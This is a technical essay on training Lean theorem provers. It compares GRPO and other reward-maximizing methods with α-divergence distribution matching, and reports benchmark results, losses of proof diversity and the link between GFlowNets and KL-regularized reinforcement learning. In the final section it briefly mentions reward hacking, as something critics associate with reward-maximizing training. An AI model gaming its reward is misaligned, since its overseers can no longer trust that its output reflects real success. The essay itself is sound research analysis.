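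## What reward-maximizing training does for provers and what it costs

By late 2026, provers trained by standard methods had almost saturated miniF2F, and AI systems had helped prove famous conjectures in Lean. A prover that samples proofs has to compete with these systems. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of their strength, and in some experiments it narrowed the range of proofs they write.

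### Where provers stand

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best miniF2F results for a prover that anyone can download. Its 32-billion-parameter model proves 93.0% of the test problems within 2,048 attempts per problem. It proves 93 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench, while the closed system Seed-Prover proves 331.

In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that edits a proof file, looks up lemmas and runs Lean repeatedly. Its 35-billion-parameter version proves 97.1% of miniF2F with one session per problem. A session counts as one attempt but can include many failed drafts.

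On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, written as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checks used several independent proof checkers and an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files couldn't interfere. Three days after the release, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate Lean-verified proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

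In September, OpenAI released a proof, formalized in Lean, that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations and driven by a smooth force can reach unbounded velocity in finite time. According to Jiang and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked concurrently on the proof for 88 hours, and the formalization took another 17 hours.

None of these results isolates the contribution of reinforcement learning, and the public records cover the proofs much better than the training. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and OpenAI's research model was also unreleased.

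### Reinforcement learning, data and search

Results from open provers allow a rough estimate of the gains and losses from reward-maximizing training. Each row below shows the effect of one change. The rows can't be ranked against each other because their tests and starting points differ.

| Prover | Change | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Reinforcement learning | miniF2F, 32 attempts | 47.1% | 49.2% | He and colleagues |
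| daVinci-Prover, 8B | More training on proof data | miniF2F, one session | 73.4% | 85.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
| daVinci-Prover, 35B | Compressing old steps when the context fills up | miniF2F, one session | 90.1% | 97.1% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 2,048 attempts instead of 32 | PutnamBench | 7.1% | 13.8% | Leang and colleagues |

Leang and colleagues first trained Pythagoras-Prover on about 800,000 Lean-verified examples, ordered from easy to hard. They then applied GRPO, with eight attempts per theorem and no KL penalty, and saw "only modest gains". They take this as a sign that the supervised data was good enough to leave the model little to learn from its own attempts.

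Reinforcement learning may still have contributed substantially to the finished Pythagoras-Prover. Most of the proofs in its supervised data came from Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained with both expert iteration and reinforcement learning. Pythagoras-Prover could therefore benefit from reinforcement learning indirectly, by imitating those proofs.

daVinci-Prover had no reinforcement learning stage of its own. Its developers trained existing models on 33.7 billion tokens of proof plans, tactic searches, repairs and agent sessions, and then fine-tuned them on about 36,000 successful sessions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, the first of these stages added an average of 13.7 points across three benchmarks. For two newer base models, it added between 0.3 and 3 points, depending on the benchmark. Here too, the students inherit whatever their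 teacher learned in its own training.

Jiang and colleagues warn against crediting a gain to reinforcement learning unless the developers report the reward, how the model interacts with Lean, and the compute budget. The table supports their caution, since better data and longer search can each produce a larger gain than a round of reinforcement learning.

### Why GRPO neglects rare proofs

He et al. trained the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem. Its advantage shrank with more attempts, and at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts, it proved fewer theorems than the original.

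With a large sampling budget, improving pass@k depends on raising the success rate for theorems that the model rarely proves. Suppose training raises every success probability by a fifth. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost 100%. For a theorem that it proves on average once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

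GRPO didn't produce this increase for rare proofs. For correct attempts at the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues compared each script's probability before and after training. The more likely a script was before training, relative to the other attempts at the same theorem, the more often training raised its probability. Training almost never did so for the rarest correct scripts. He and colleagues call this rank bias. They point out that the GRPO objective doesn't itself favour likely proofs, and suspect that the optimizer causes the bias.

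A simple model shows how this can happen. Take the lopsided example from earlier, with proofs A, B and C at probabilities 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and 900 failures at 0.001 each. Give every script its own adjustable parameter, a logit, which determines its probability relative to the others. With a success rate of 10%, GRPO scores each correct attempt at about +3 and each failure at about −0.33. The gradient for a script's logit is its probability times its score:

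| Script | Gradient for its logit | Gradient minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | +0.220 |
| B | 0.045 | +0.025 |
| C | 0.015 | −0.005 |

The average logit increase, weighted by probability, is 0.020. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a script becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than this. C therefore becomes slightly less likely even though Lean accepts it. If all the failures were the same script, however, the first step would make all three proofs more likely. Scripts in a real network also share parameters, so this example illustrates one possible cause of rank bias but doesn't establish that it was the cause here.

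### A penalty for likely proofs

He et al. tested two remedies. The first is to take several gradient steps on each batch of attempts. Likely proofs tend to reach GRPO's cap on updates first, so later steps act mainly on the less likely ones. This is slow because each extra step added about 70 seconds to the 120 seconds needed to generate and check a batch.

The other remedy reduces the reward for correct proofs that the policy already finds likely. If v is Lean's verdict and G is the number of attempts in the group, the reward becomes

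r = v · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G),

where the most likely attempt has rank 0. In a group of 32, the most likely attempt earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely earns 0.99. A failure still earns 0.

In a group of four attempts where only the most likely and the least likely succeed, plain GRPO scores both successes at +1. With the penalty, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.94 and their scores are 0.77 and 1.21, respectively, so training reinforces the rarer proof more strongly.

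The penalty can also make correct proofs less likely. If 31 of 32 attempts succeed and the least likely one fails, the average reward is 0.84. The 12 most likely proofs earn less than that, so GRPO lowers their probabilities. This may help explain why the penalty slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The penalty flattens the distribution over proofs, but it doesn't specify how often each proof should appear, as a target distribution would.

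During one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707, GRPO proved 7,860, and GRPO with the penalty and two gradient steps per batch proved 8,065. The improved version also had a KL penalty five times as large, which on its own did not improve coverage much. Each theorem appeared only once, so these figures reflect some ability to generalize. The number of distinct proofs per training step fell at first and later recovered in the improved version, but kept falling in the others.

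A larger run on 11,000 theorems gave less clear results. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved.

| Model | Held-out, 32 attempts | Held-out, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised version | 78.3 | 83.1 | 47.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 84.8 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| GRPO with both remedies | 84.3 | 88.8 | 48.8 | 50.6 |

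The improved version leads DeepSeek's by 1.3 points in one column and trails it slightly in the other three. These differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version also beat its supervised version at 128 attempts, so reward maximization doesn't always reduce coverage at around this many attempts. A strong ordinary baseline may already avoid much of the loss of coverage that a sampling method is meant to fix.

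### The same few opening moves

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, looked for narrowing in the finished DeepSeek model, using the 244 miniF2F test problems. The baseline repeated the same prompt with different random seeds. The alternative combined 15 openings with 8 hints to make 120 prompts, and each run used the first 16, 32 or 64 of them. The openings were 14 tactic commands, such as `simp` or `intro`, plus an empty one. The hints were 7 short comments suggesting a tactic, plus an empty one.

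| Prompts | Proved in 16 attempts | In 32 | In 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt each time | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Grid of openings and hints | 55 | 58 | 60 |

With the ordinary prompt, doubling the budget from 32 to 64 attempts yielded no new theorems. Burton ran this comparison only once, but repeated the 16-attempt test with three seeds, in which the grid gained 17, 9 and 11 theorems.

Varying the wording alone did not help. In 16 attempts, the prover proved 38 theorems with paraphrased instructions, the same as the baseline, and only 25 with meaningless comments. It proved 48 with hints but no forced opening. Some forced openings are automated tactics that can finish a proof alone, but they did so in only 3 of 24 newly proved cases. Most of the extra theorems were easy ones that other provers solved routinely, so the narrowing made this prover miss problems well within reach of similar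 models.

Burton also counted the first tactics in the 64-attempt run. For 120 of the 244 theorems, every recorded sample began with the same tactic. The log contains 13,159 samples instead of the 15,616 that 64 attempts per theorem would produce, which suggests that sampling stopped once a theorem was proved, leaving some theorems with too few samples to show any variety. Even if all 42 proved theorems are among the 120, the model still used the same first tactic in all 64 attempts for at least 78 of the 202 unproved theorems. Burton sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which itself reduces variety.

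The evidence that reinforcement learning caused this narrowing is weaker. Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created both the ability and its collapse, because the pretrained base model proved no theorems. But this comparison leaves out the supervised stage. In tests by He and colleagues, the supervised version already proved 47.1% of miniF2F in 32 attempts. Most of the ability therefore came before reinforcement learning, and the narrowing may have too. Running the grid on the supervised version would help show whether it did.

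Scores for the same model also differ greatly. For DeepSeek's reinforcement-learned prover, He and colleagues measured 49.2% in 32 attempts, while Burton measured 17.2%. The hints may have helped partly by making up for an unsuitable prompt or sampling setup.

Results for other provers are also inconclusive. Goedel-Prover-SFT, which had no reinforcement learning, also gained nothing between 16 and 32 attempts, so a plateau isn't specific to reward maximization. It proved ten fewer theorems on average with the grid. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had reinforcement learning, went from 126 theorems to 127 with the grid, and the 127 included three that no other model or unprompted run in the study had proved. Burton acknowledges that a prover with a higher starting score may have less to gain from hints, whatever its training.

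### A shift towards balanced proofs

Pass@k doesn't measure which kinds of proof a model has stopped writing. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the shape of proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2. It looks at tactics that split a goal into exactly two parts, and calls a proof balanced if both parts took about the same amount of work and right-heavy if the second took more.

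| Source of proofs | Balanced | Left-heavy | Right-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training data | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| Final model, same theorems | 56% | 16% | 29% |
| Final model, different theorems | 68% | 19% | 13% |

The idea came from experiments with an arithmetic puzzle, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. In an expression such as A/(B − C/D), the model must write the division sign before it works out the complicated part. After GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by a combination of three, compared with 77% when it divided a combination of three by one number. Park and colleagues suggest that proofs with a long second part are harder for a similar reason, and that reinforcement learning therefore reinforces them less.

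The supervised version of Goedel-Prover-V2 wasn't available, so the comparison uses that model's training data instead. The shift also doesn't by itself show a loss that posterior sampling would prevent. Suppose the supervised model attempted the three shapes in the same proportions as its training data, and right-heavy attempts succeeded three quarters as often as the others. Keeping only accepted proofs would then give 56% balanced, 15% left-heavy and 29% right-heavy, almost exactly the final model's proportions on the same theorems. An ideal sampler for the filtered target would show the same shift. To detect a collapse, researchers would have to compare the final model's proofs with the supervised model's accepted proofs for each theorem.

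### When lost diversity matters

Someone who wants a single proof loses nothing if the policy always writes the same correct one. Rare proofs have much more room to help on benchmarks harder than miniF2F. One daVinci-Prover model scores 97.1% on miniF2F, so it rarely needs another attempt there, but it proves only 42.0% of FATE-H, a set of hard algebra problems, in one session. Pythagoras-Prover almost doubles its PutnamBench score when it gets 2,048 attempts instead of 32.

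An agent can also revise a failed proof instead of relying on a lucky sample. Burton acknowledges that systems that read Lean's errors, look up lemmas and repair their work already reduce the problem in practice. On PutnamBench, the 35-billion-parameter daVinci-Prover had completed proofs in 6.9% of sessions by its fifth draft and in 14.7% by the end of the session. Letting it work past the limit of its context window raised its FATE-H score from 16.3% to the 42.0% above. These gains are far larger than the differences He and colleagues found between versions of GRPO.

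Fresh attempts are still useful when a prover can revise its proofs because, as Leang and colleagues point out, a repair may inherit the mistake in the original plan. A fresh attempt helps most when it differs from the old one. Leang and colleagues compared 1,024 fresh attempts by Pythagoras-Prover with 184 attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2 that each included three rounds of correction. With similar estimated compute, the two provers solved 88 and 86 PutnamBench problems respectively. They differ in training as well as search method, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better, but it shows that restarting remains competitive.

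Losing a rare successful approach can also remove the training signal for a theorem, because GRPO needs at least one success per group. An agent that revises its work could recover some of this signal, but Burton didn't test whether such agents still lose diversity.

### Posterior sampling at the frontier

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have reported training a frontier prover by posterior sampling. Jiang and colleagues survey systems up to October 2026 and describe supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and search-based methods such as expert iteration. The closest method they mention is *FlowBalance* (2026), which they call a borderline case because its rewards come from checking informal answers rather than from Lean.

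FlowBalance combines the verifier's verdict with a guidance signal from the model itself. A favourable signal raises the target weight of an accepted answer but lowers that of a rejected one, so the model can't reinforce a mistake just because it looks convincing. In a worked example with one correct answer and one plausible but wrong answer, the correct answer's target probability is 0.894, compared with 0.817 using the verdict alone.

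Among large general-purpose models, Kimi K1.5 and K2 come closest, but their variant of trajectory balance doesn't train toward the filtered target. Anthropic and OpenAI may use methods they haven't described. The most direct public test in Lean is still the comparison by Kruszewski and colleagues.

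## Matching a filtered distribution in Lean: the comparison with reinforcement learning

In December 2025, Kruszewski and colleagues at NAVER Labs Europe published an experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover towards the filtered target, where accepted proofs keep the relative probabilities the base model gave them. They are outside Bengio's group and didn't use a GFlowNet, but a GFlowNet with that target would have the same optimum, so the experiment is the best public evidence on whether distribution matching produces a better Lean prover. They compared their method with seven reward-maximizing baselines on the same theorems. It proved many more theorems than plain GRPO when both had 256 attempts. Its lead over the untrained base model was small enough to be chance.

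### A policy gradient with a different reward

An ordinary policy-gradient method samples a script, gets a reward, and changes the script's log-probability in proportion to that reward. Distributional policy gradients do the same, but replace the verifier's result with a pseudo-reward that depends on how far the script's current probability is from its target probability. Marc Dymetman, one of the paper's four authors, had worked on such methods since 2019.

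The pseudo-reward depends on how one measures the mismatch. Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a family with one adjustable number α between 0 and 1:

D_α(π, p) = (1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

As α approaches 0, this becomes forward KL, and as α approaches 1, it becomes reverse KL. Differentiating it gives, up to a constant factor, the pseudo-reward

r(y) = (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1.

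The resulting method is called α-DPG. Subtracting 1 doesn't affect the average update, because probabilities sum to 1. A rejected script has p(y) = 0, so its pseudo-reward is −1 for every α.

Take the three proofs with target probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and suppose that the policy has drifted towards A:

| Script | Policy | p/π | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.889 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.0001 |
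| B | 0.010 | 15 | 14 | 2.9 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.001 | 50 | 49 | 6.1 | 0.004 |
| Rejected | 0.100 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, every accepted proof gets almost 0 and every failure gets −1. These values are almost equal to Lean's verdict minus 1, so the update is practically a plain policy gradient on the verdict. At α = 0, a sample of C has 49 times as much weight in the update as a failure, and A becomes slightly less likely even though Lean accepts it.

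Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an identity that separates the two things α trades off. Let q be the probability that Lean accepts the policy's output, and π_acc the policy's distribution over its accepted outputs. Then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − q^α) / (α(1 − α)) + q^α · D_α(π_acc, p).

The first term penalizes failures and the second penalizes wrong proportions among accepted proofs. At α = 0.999, the penalty is about 100 for a 10% failure rate but only about 0.2 for always writing A. A policy that fails half the time but writes the three proofs in the right proportions is closer to the target than one that always writes A if α is below about 0.24, and farther from it if α is above that.

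At α = 0, one round of expert iteration from the base model is a much simpler way to follow the same gradient. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that their version wastes fewer samples, because the updated policy succeeds more often than the base model, and that it always learns from fresh proofs instead of overfitting to a fixed pool. But their main results don't include the simpler method as a baseline, so they don't show how much these advantages help in Lean.

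### What the implementation changes

Computing p/π requires Z, the base model's acceptance rate for the theorem. In the first version of the paper, the researchers estimated Z beforehand from 128 attempts by the base model and set a minimum of 0.0001 for the estimate. They also capped pseudo-rewards at 10, because training was unstable without a cap when α was 0.5 or less.

The cap doesn't change the ideal solution, because if the policy matches the target exactly, every ratio is 1 and the cap never applies. But if the policy can't match the target, the cap weakens the correction where the method is supposed to help. In the example with α = 0, it cuts the push towards C by four fifths.

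The later version, presented at ICLR 2026, estimates Z during training from the four attempts at the current theorem. This worked about as well as the 128-attempt estimate and needs no extra attempts. But if the same four attempts are used for both the estimate and the update, a single success among them has an estimated ratio of 4, whether the proof is common or rare. The method can then distinguish neglected proofs from overused ones only when at least two attempts succeed. No ratio can exceed 4, so a forgotten proof never gets the very large correction that exact forward KL would give it.

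### The experiment

The base model was the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which He and colleagues had also used. The theorems came from Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style problems translated into Lean. The researchers took about 10,000 known to be solvable and held out 200 for testing.

Training ran for 200 iterations, not quite three passes through the data, on a single machine with four A100 GPUs. Each iteration used 128 theorems with four attempts at each, and scripts could be at most 1,024 tokens long. The baselines also made 512 attempts per iteration, but two of them, the rank penalty of He and colleagues and a method that maximizes pass@k directly, used 16 theorems with 32 attempts each.

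For the test, each prover made 256 attempts at every held-out theorem. Pass@256 is then simply the share of theorems with at least one accepted proof, and half a percentage point is one theorem. The conference version gives these scores, in percent:

| Prover | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with a high KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with the rank penalty | 67.7 | 86.0 |
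| Direct pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |

ReMax, GPG and RLOO are other reward-maximizing algorithms that, like GRPO, need no second network to estimate rewards. RLOO scored almost the same as GRPO.

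GRPO raised pass@1 by 15 points but lost 11 theorems at 256 attempts, reproducing the loss of coverage that He and colleagues had found with the same base model. With α = 0.25, the prover solved 15 more theorems than GRPO, but its precision was 8 points lower.

The α = 0.96 prover has nearly GRPO's precision and nearly the base model's coverage, but results at neighbouring values make it doubtful that 0.96 is really the best compromise. Coverage was 84.5% at α = 0.95, 86.0% at 0.96 and 81.5% at 0.97, and nothing in the mathematics explains a drop of nine theorems when α changes by 0.01. With 13 values of α tested on the same 200 theorems, some were bound to look good by luck.

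*Distribution Matching Prevents Mode Collapse in Training Reasoning Models* (2026), a blog post summarizing the work, describes the results as a clean trade-off between precision and coverage. The results broadly support this, since the highest values of α give the best precision and the lowest give the best coverage. But from α = 0.5 to α = 0.9, precision rises from 62.8% to 67.0% while coverage hardly changes. It is 86.5% at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.75, and 86.0% at α = 0.9.

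### Four theorems out of 200

At α = 0.25, the trained prover solved four more theorems than the base model, a gain of two percentage points. It solved seven that the base model missed and missed three that the base model solved. Kruszewski and colleagues test differences by resampling the theorems. For these counts, that procedure gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain isn't statistically significant. GPG's net loss of 11 theorems (14 lost, 3 gained) is significant by the same calculation.

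Resampling theorems also doesn't account for variation between training runs. The two versions of the paper give some idea of how much that matters. Coverage at α = 0.5, the best setting in the first version, fell from 88.5% to 86.5% in the second, while coverage at α = 0.25 rose from 87.0% to 88.5%. The method of estimating Z also changed between versions, but these shifts are as large as the gain.

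There is better evidence that the method improves precision without losing coverage. All the α-DPG provers with α between 0 and 0.9 beat the base model's pass@1 by 6 to 12 points, and none lost more than one theorem. But GRPO with a high KL penalty also did this, as did GRPO with the rank penalty, which nearly equals α = 0.9 on both scores. ReMax comes within three theorems of α = 0.96 at the same precision. Distribution matching looks much better when it is compared only with plain GRPO.

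None of the provers is close to the filtered target. An exact sampler would prove every theorem the base model can prove on the first attempt, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. The prover with α = 0.25 closed about a fifth of the gap between 55.3% and 86.5%, and GRPO closed about half. The target gives failed proofs zero probability, but the α = 0.25 prover still failed on 38% of attempts.

### Which theorems a prover gains and loses

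To see where the losses come from, Kruszewski and colleagues sorted the held-out theorems by the base model's success rate. A theorem is easy if at least 80% of attempts succeed, medium if 20% to 80% do, and hard if fewer than 20% do. There were 64 easy theorems, 64 medium and 45 hard, and the base model never proved the other 27.

| Prover | Medium theorems that became easy | Newly proved | No longer proved |
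|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 51 | 4 | 5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 54 | 6 | 12 |
| GRPO with the rank penalty | 53 | 6 | 7 |
| ReMax | 54 | 6 | 10 |
| GPG | 57 | 3 | 14 |

Nearly all the lost theorems had been hard for the base model. After reward maximization, the model was much more reliable at finding proofs it had already found fairly often, but it stopped finding some of the rare ones. With α = 0.25, the prover improved on fewer medium theorems but kept nearly all the hard ones.

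The paper's own example is more dramatic, with 21 of the 45 hard theorems becoming unsolved under GRPO. But that breakdown leaves 49 theorems unproved in total, which implies a pass@256 of 75.5% for GRPO instead of the 81.0% in the main results. The 75.5% matches a score in an appendix to the paper's first version, so the breakdown probably comes from an earlier run. GPG, which has the same coverage as GRPO in the main results, lost 13 of the 45.

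The blog post calls a theorem "unsolved" if the prover finds no correct proof in 256 attempts. A theorem that the prover can prove once in 500 attempts, on average, has a 60% chance of being labeled unsolved. The base model may therefore have already been able to prove some of the seven newly proved theorems, and the trained prover may still be able to prove some of the lost ones.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

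Kruszewski and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's loss of diversity to reverse KL rather than the target. The experiment is well suited to testing this view because changing α changes the divergence but not the target. Higher values of α did reduce diversity and coverage.

The GRPO run with a high KL penalty (β = 0.1) complicates the argument. It also minimizes reverse KL, and at this penalty the tilted target is nearly the same as the filtered one for most of these theorems. Yet it kept all the base model's coverage and nearly all its diversity. Its pass@1 reached only 60.7%, so it probably stopped far from its optimum, where it might have lost more coverage or diversity.

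The provers that gained the least precision generally kept the most diversity, perhaps partly because training had changed them less. One could test this by saving a GRPO checkpoint when its pass@1 reaches 62% and comparing its coverage with that of the α = 0.25 prover. If the two were equal, stopping GRPO early would work as well as using a new loss.

A divergence affects both the path that training takes and the best policy that a limited network can reach, and Kruszewski and colleagues ask which of these matters for diversity. They propose starting with a low α and raising it during training. If this keeps more diversity than training at the high α throughout, the path matters; otherwise, the best reachable policy probably explains the diversity.

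### Measuring the variety of proofs

To measure diversity more directly, the researchers counted the tactics and premises in all 256 attempts at each theorem. A premise is a lemma or earlier theorem that a proof uses. If pᵢ is the share of uses that go to tactic i, the two indices are:

- Gini–Simpson index: 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two uses picked at random involve different tactics
- Shannon entropy: −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 if every use is the same tactic and ln n if n tactics are equally common

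If half of all uses are `simp` and a quarter each are `intro` and `rw`, the first index is 0.625 and the second is 1.04. The paper prints the entropy formula with an extra 1 in front, which would add 1 to every score and leave the differences unchanged.

| Prover | Tactic entropy | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO with the rank penalty | 2.13 | 3.23 |
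| GRPO with a high KL penalty | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 2.65 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 2.34 | 3.47 |

Entropy is the logarithm of the effective number of tactics, so GRPO's drop in entropy from 2.81 to 1.64 means that this number fell by a factor of about three. At α = 0.25, the effective number of tactics fell by only 15%. Across provers, higher diversity was correlated with higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

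The indices cover all attempts, including those that Lean rejected. These failures make up 45% of the base model's output. If they use a wider mix of tactics than correct proofs do, removing them would lower the entropy, so an exact sampler for the filtered target might score below the base model without losing any correct proofs. Computing the indices on accepted proofs alone would give a fairer comparison.

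Tactic counts also don't measure how many different arguments a prover uses, because scripts with different tactics can carry out the same argument and scripts with the same tactics can carry out different ones. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared how many different approaches to a problem models cover in informal mathematics. With a 3-billion-parameter model and three training seeds per method, every form of reinforcement learning tested covered fewer approaches than the base model, by roughly 4 to 7 standard deviations. Methods designed to preserve diversity did no better than GRPO, and coverage kept falling as training continued. These results don't carry over directly to Lean, where each new approach can prove a theorem that the others can't, but they do make tactic counts weak evidence that a prover has kept its range of strategies.

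### Proofs the base model already found likely

Kruszewski and colleagues also tested whether training produced new kinds of proof. They had each prover write 16 solutions to one held-out theorem and computed each solution's perplexity under the base model, a per-token measure of how unlikely the text is under that model. All the provers wrote solutions that were already likely under the base model, and the GRPO-trained prover wrote the same script all 16 times.

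This is what one would expect if training mostly redistributes probability among proofs the base model could already write, as the filtered target requires. But a single theorem can't establish this, and new solutions would most likely come from theorems the base model rarely or never proves. A prover that matched the filtered target perfectly would be much more reliable than the base model, but it would never prove a theorem that the base model has no chance of proving. To get past this limit, developers would have to improve the base model, for example by making the trained prover the new base and giving it harder theorems.

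### Other models and longer proofs

The main comparison uses one base model and short proofs. The first version of the paper adds a preliminary test with Kimina-Prover-Distill, a 1.7-billion-parameter prover, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. GRPO's pass@k curve flattened after 8 attempts. The α = 0.5 prover overtook GRPO after 16 attempts and stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

Long outputs are hard for this method because p/π is a product of one ratio per token, so small numerical errors accumulate. If each token's ratio has an independent random error of 1%, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 1.4 after 1,024 tokens and 2.5 after 8,192. Training on the longer attempts was unstable in the usual 16-bit number format, so the researchers had to switch to a more precise one. The problem would be worse for the agents that now lead Lean benchmarks, because their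 sessions include many drafts and tool calls.

On informal mathematics, the trade-off was less attractive. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 2,304 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and tested it on a different set, Minerva. GRPO raised pass@1 from 11.4% to 30.9% and lowered pass@256 by less than a percentage point, so there was little lost coverage to recover. The α-DPG model with the best coverage, trained with α = 0.9, raised pass@256 from the base model's 61.8% to 64.7%, but its pass@1 was only 21.5%. RLOO scored 30.4% on pass@1 and 63.3% on pass@256, slightly better on both than α-DPG with α = 0.999.

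### Rivals in 2026

The closest follow-ups from 2026 test distribution matching outside Lean, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated this comparison with a newer prover. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds a term to GRPO that penalizes the squared difference between the policy's distribution over a group of sampled answers and a target based on their rewards. The gain on mathematical reasoning was about 2%. The paper argues that minimizing forward KL directly is intractable because it requires samples from the target. α-DPG avoids this by reweighting the policy's own samples, but a proof the policy never writes gets no weight, however large its ratio would be.

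*Beyond Mode Collapse* also argues that FlowRL, the GFlowNet-based method for informal reasoning, can still lose modes because it minimizes reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues didn't include FlowRL or any other trajectory-balance method among their baselines. Their results therefore support matching a distribution with a suitable divergence, but don't show whether a GFlowNet would do as well in Lean.

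Distribution matching doesn't help on every task. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) compared it with reward maximization on two moral reasoning benchmarks, where the researchers had expected diversity to matter. With two base models, distribution matching was not significantly better on either benchmark.

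## Whether GFlowNet training differs mathematically from reward maximization

Ho and colleagues contrast GFlowNets with reward-maximizing reinforcement learning, which they associate with reward hacking and collapse onto a few proofs, but also call them "a maximum entropy RL algorithm". Both descriptions can be right because reinforcement learning covers several objectives. A GFlowNet has a different optimum from plain reward maximization, but it can have exactly the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it also follows the same average gradient if it trains only on its own samples.

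### The posterior inside KL-regularized reinforcement learning

For one theorem, KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes

J(π) = E_π[v(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ base),

where E_π is the average over scripts that the policy writes. The tilted target from earlier is p_β(y) = base(y) · exp(v(y)/β) / Z_β. Substituting it into the reverse KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ p_β) = E_π[log π(y) − log base(y) − v(y)/β + log Z_β]

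= KL(π ‖ base) − E_π[v(y)]/β + log Z_β.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · log Z_β − β · KL(π ‖ p_β).

Since Z_β doesn't depend on the policy, maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the tilted target. The example with proofs A, B and C at 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005 confirms this for β = 0.25:

| Policy | Acceptance rate | KL from base | J | Reverse KL to tilted target |
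|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Always A | 1 | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Filtered | 1 | 2.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Tilted | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.46 | 0 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the same objective from Bayes' rule. For provers, if a leaky checker passes every valid proof and passes an invalid one with probability e^(−1/β), or 1.8% at β = 0.25, then the tilted target is the exact posterior over the base model's scripts, given that the checker passed the script. Kruszewski and colleagues restate the result for a verifier.

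Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the KL-regularized method works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Without the KL penalty, training tends to degrade a language model's fluency and diversity. A method that minimizes forward KL instead, and so isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, gets comparable results.

This undermines the contrast between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning only for provers trained with a KL penalty. Leang and colleagues trained Pythagoras-Prover without one, as did Kruszewski and colleagues with their standard GRPO baseline. The contrast holds for these provers because their objective gives the same score to every policy that always writes accepted proofs.

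### A GFlowNet as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus

In maximum-entropy (or entropy-regularized) reinforcement learning, the bonus for randomness is the entropy H(π) = −E_π[log π(y)]. If the reward for a finished script is log R(y), the same algebra as above gives

E_π[log R(y)] + H(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ R/Z).

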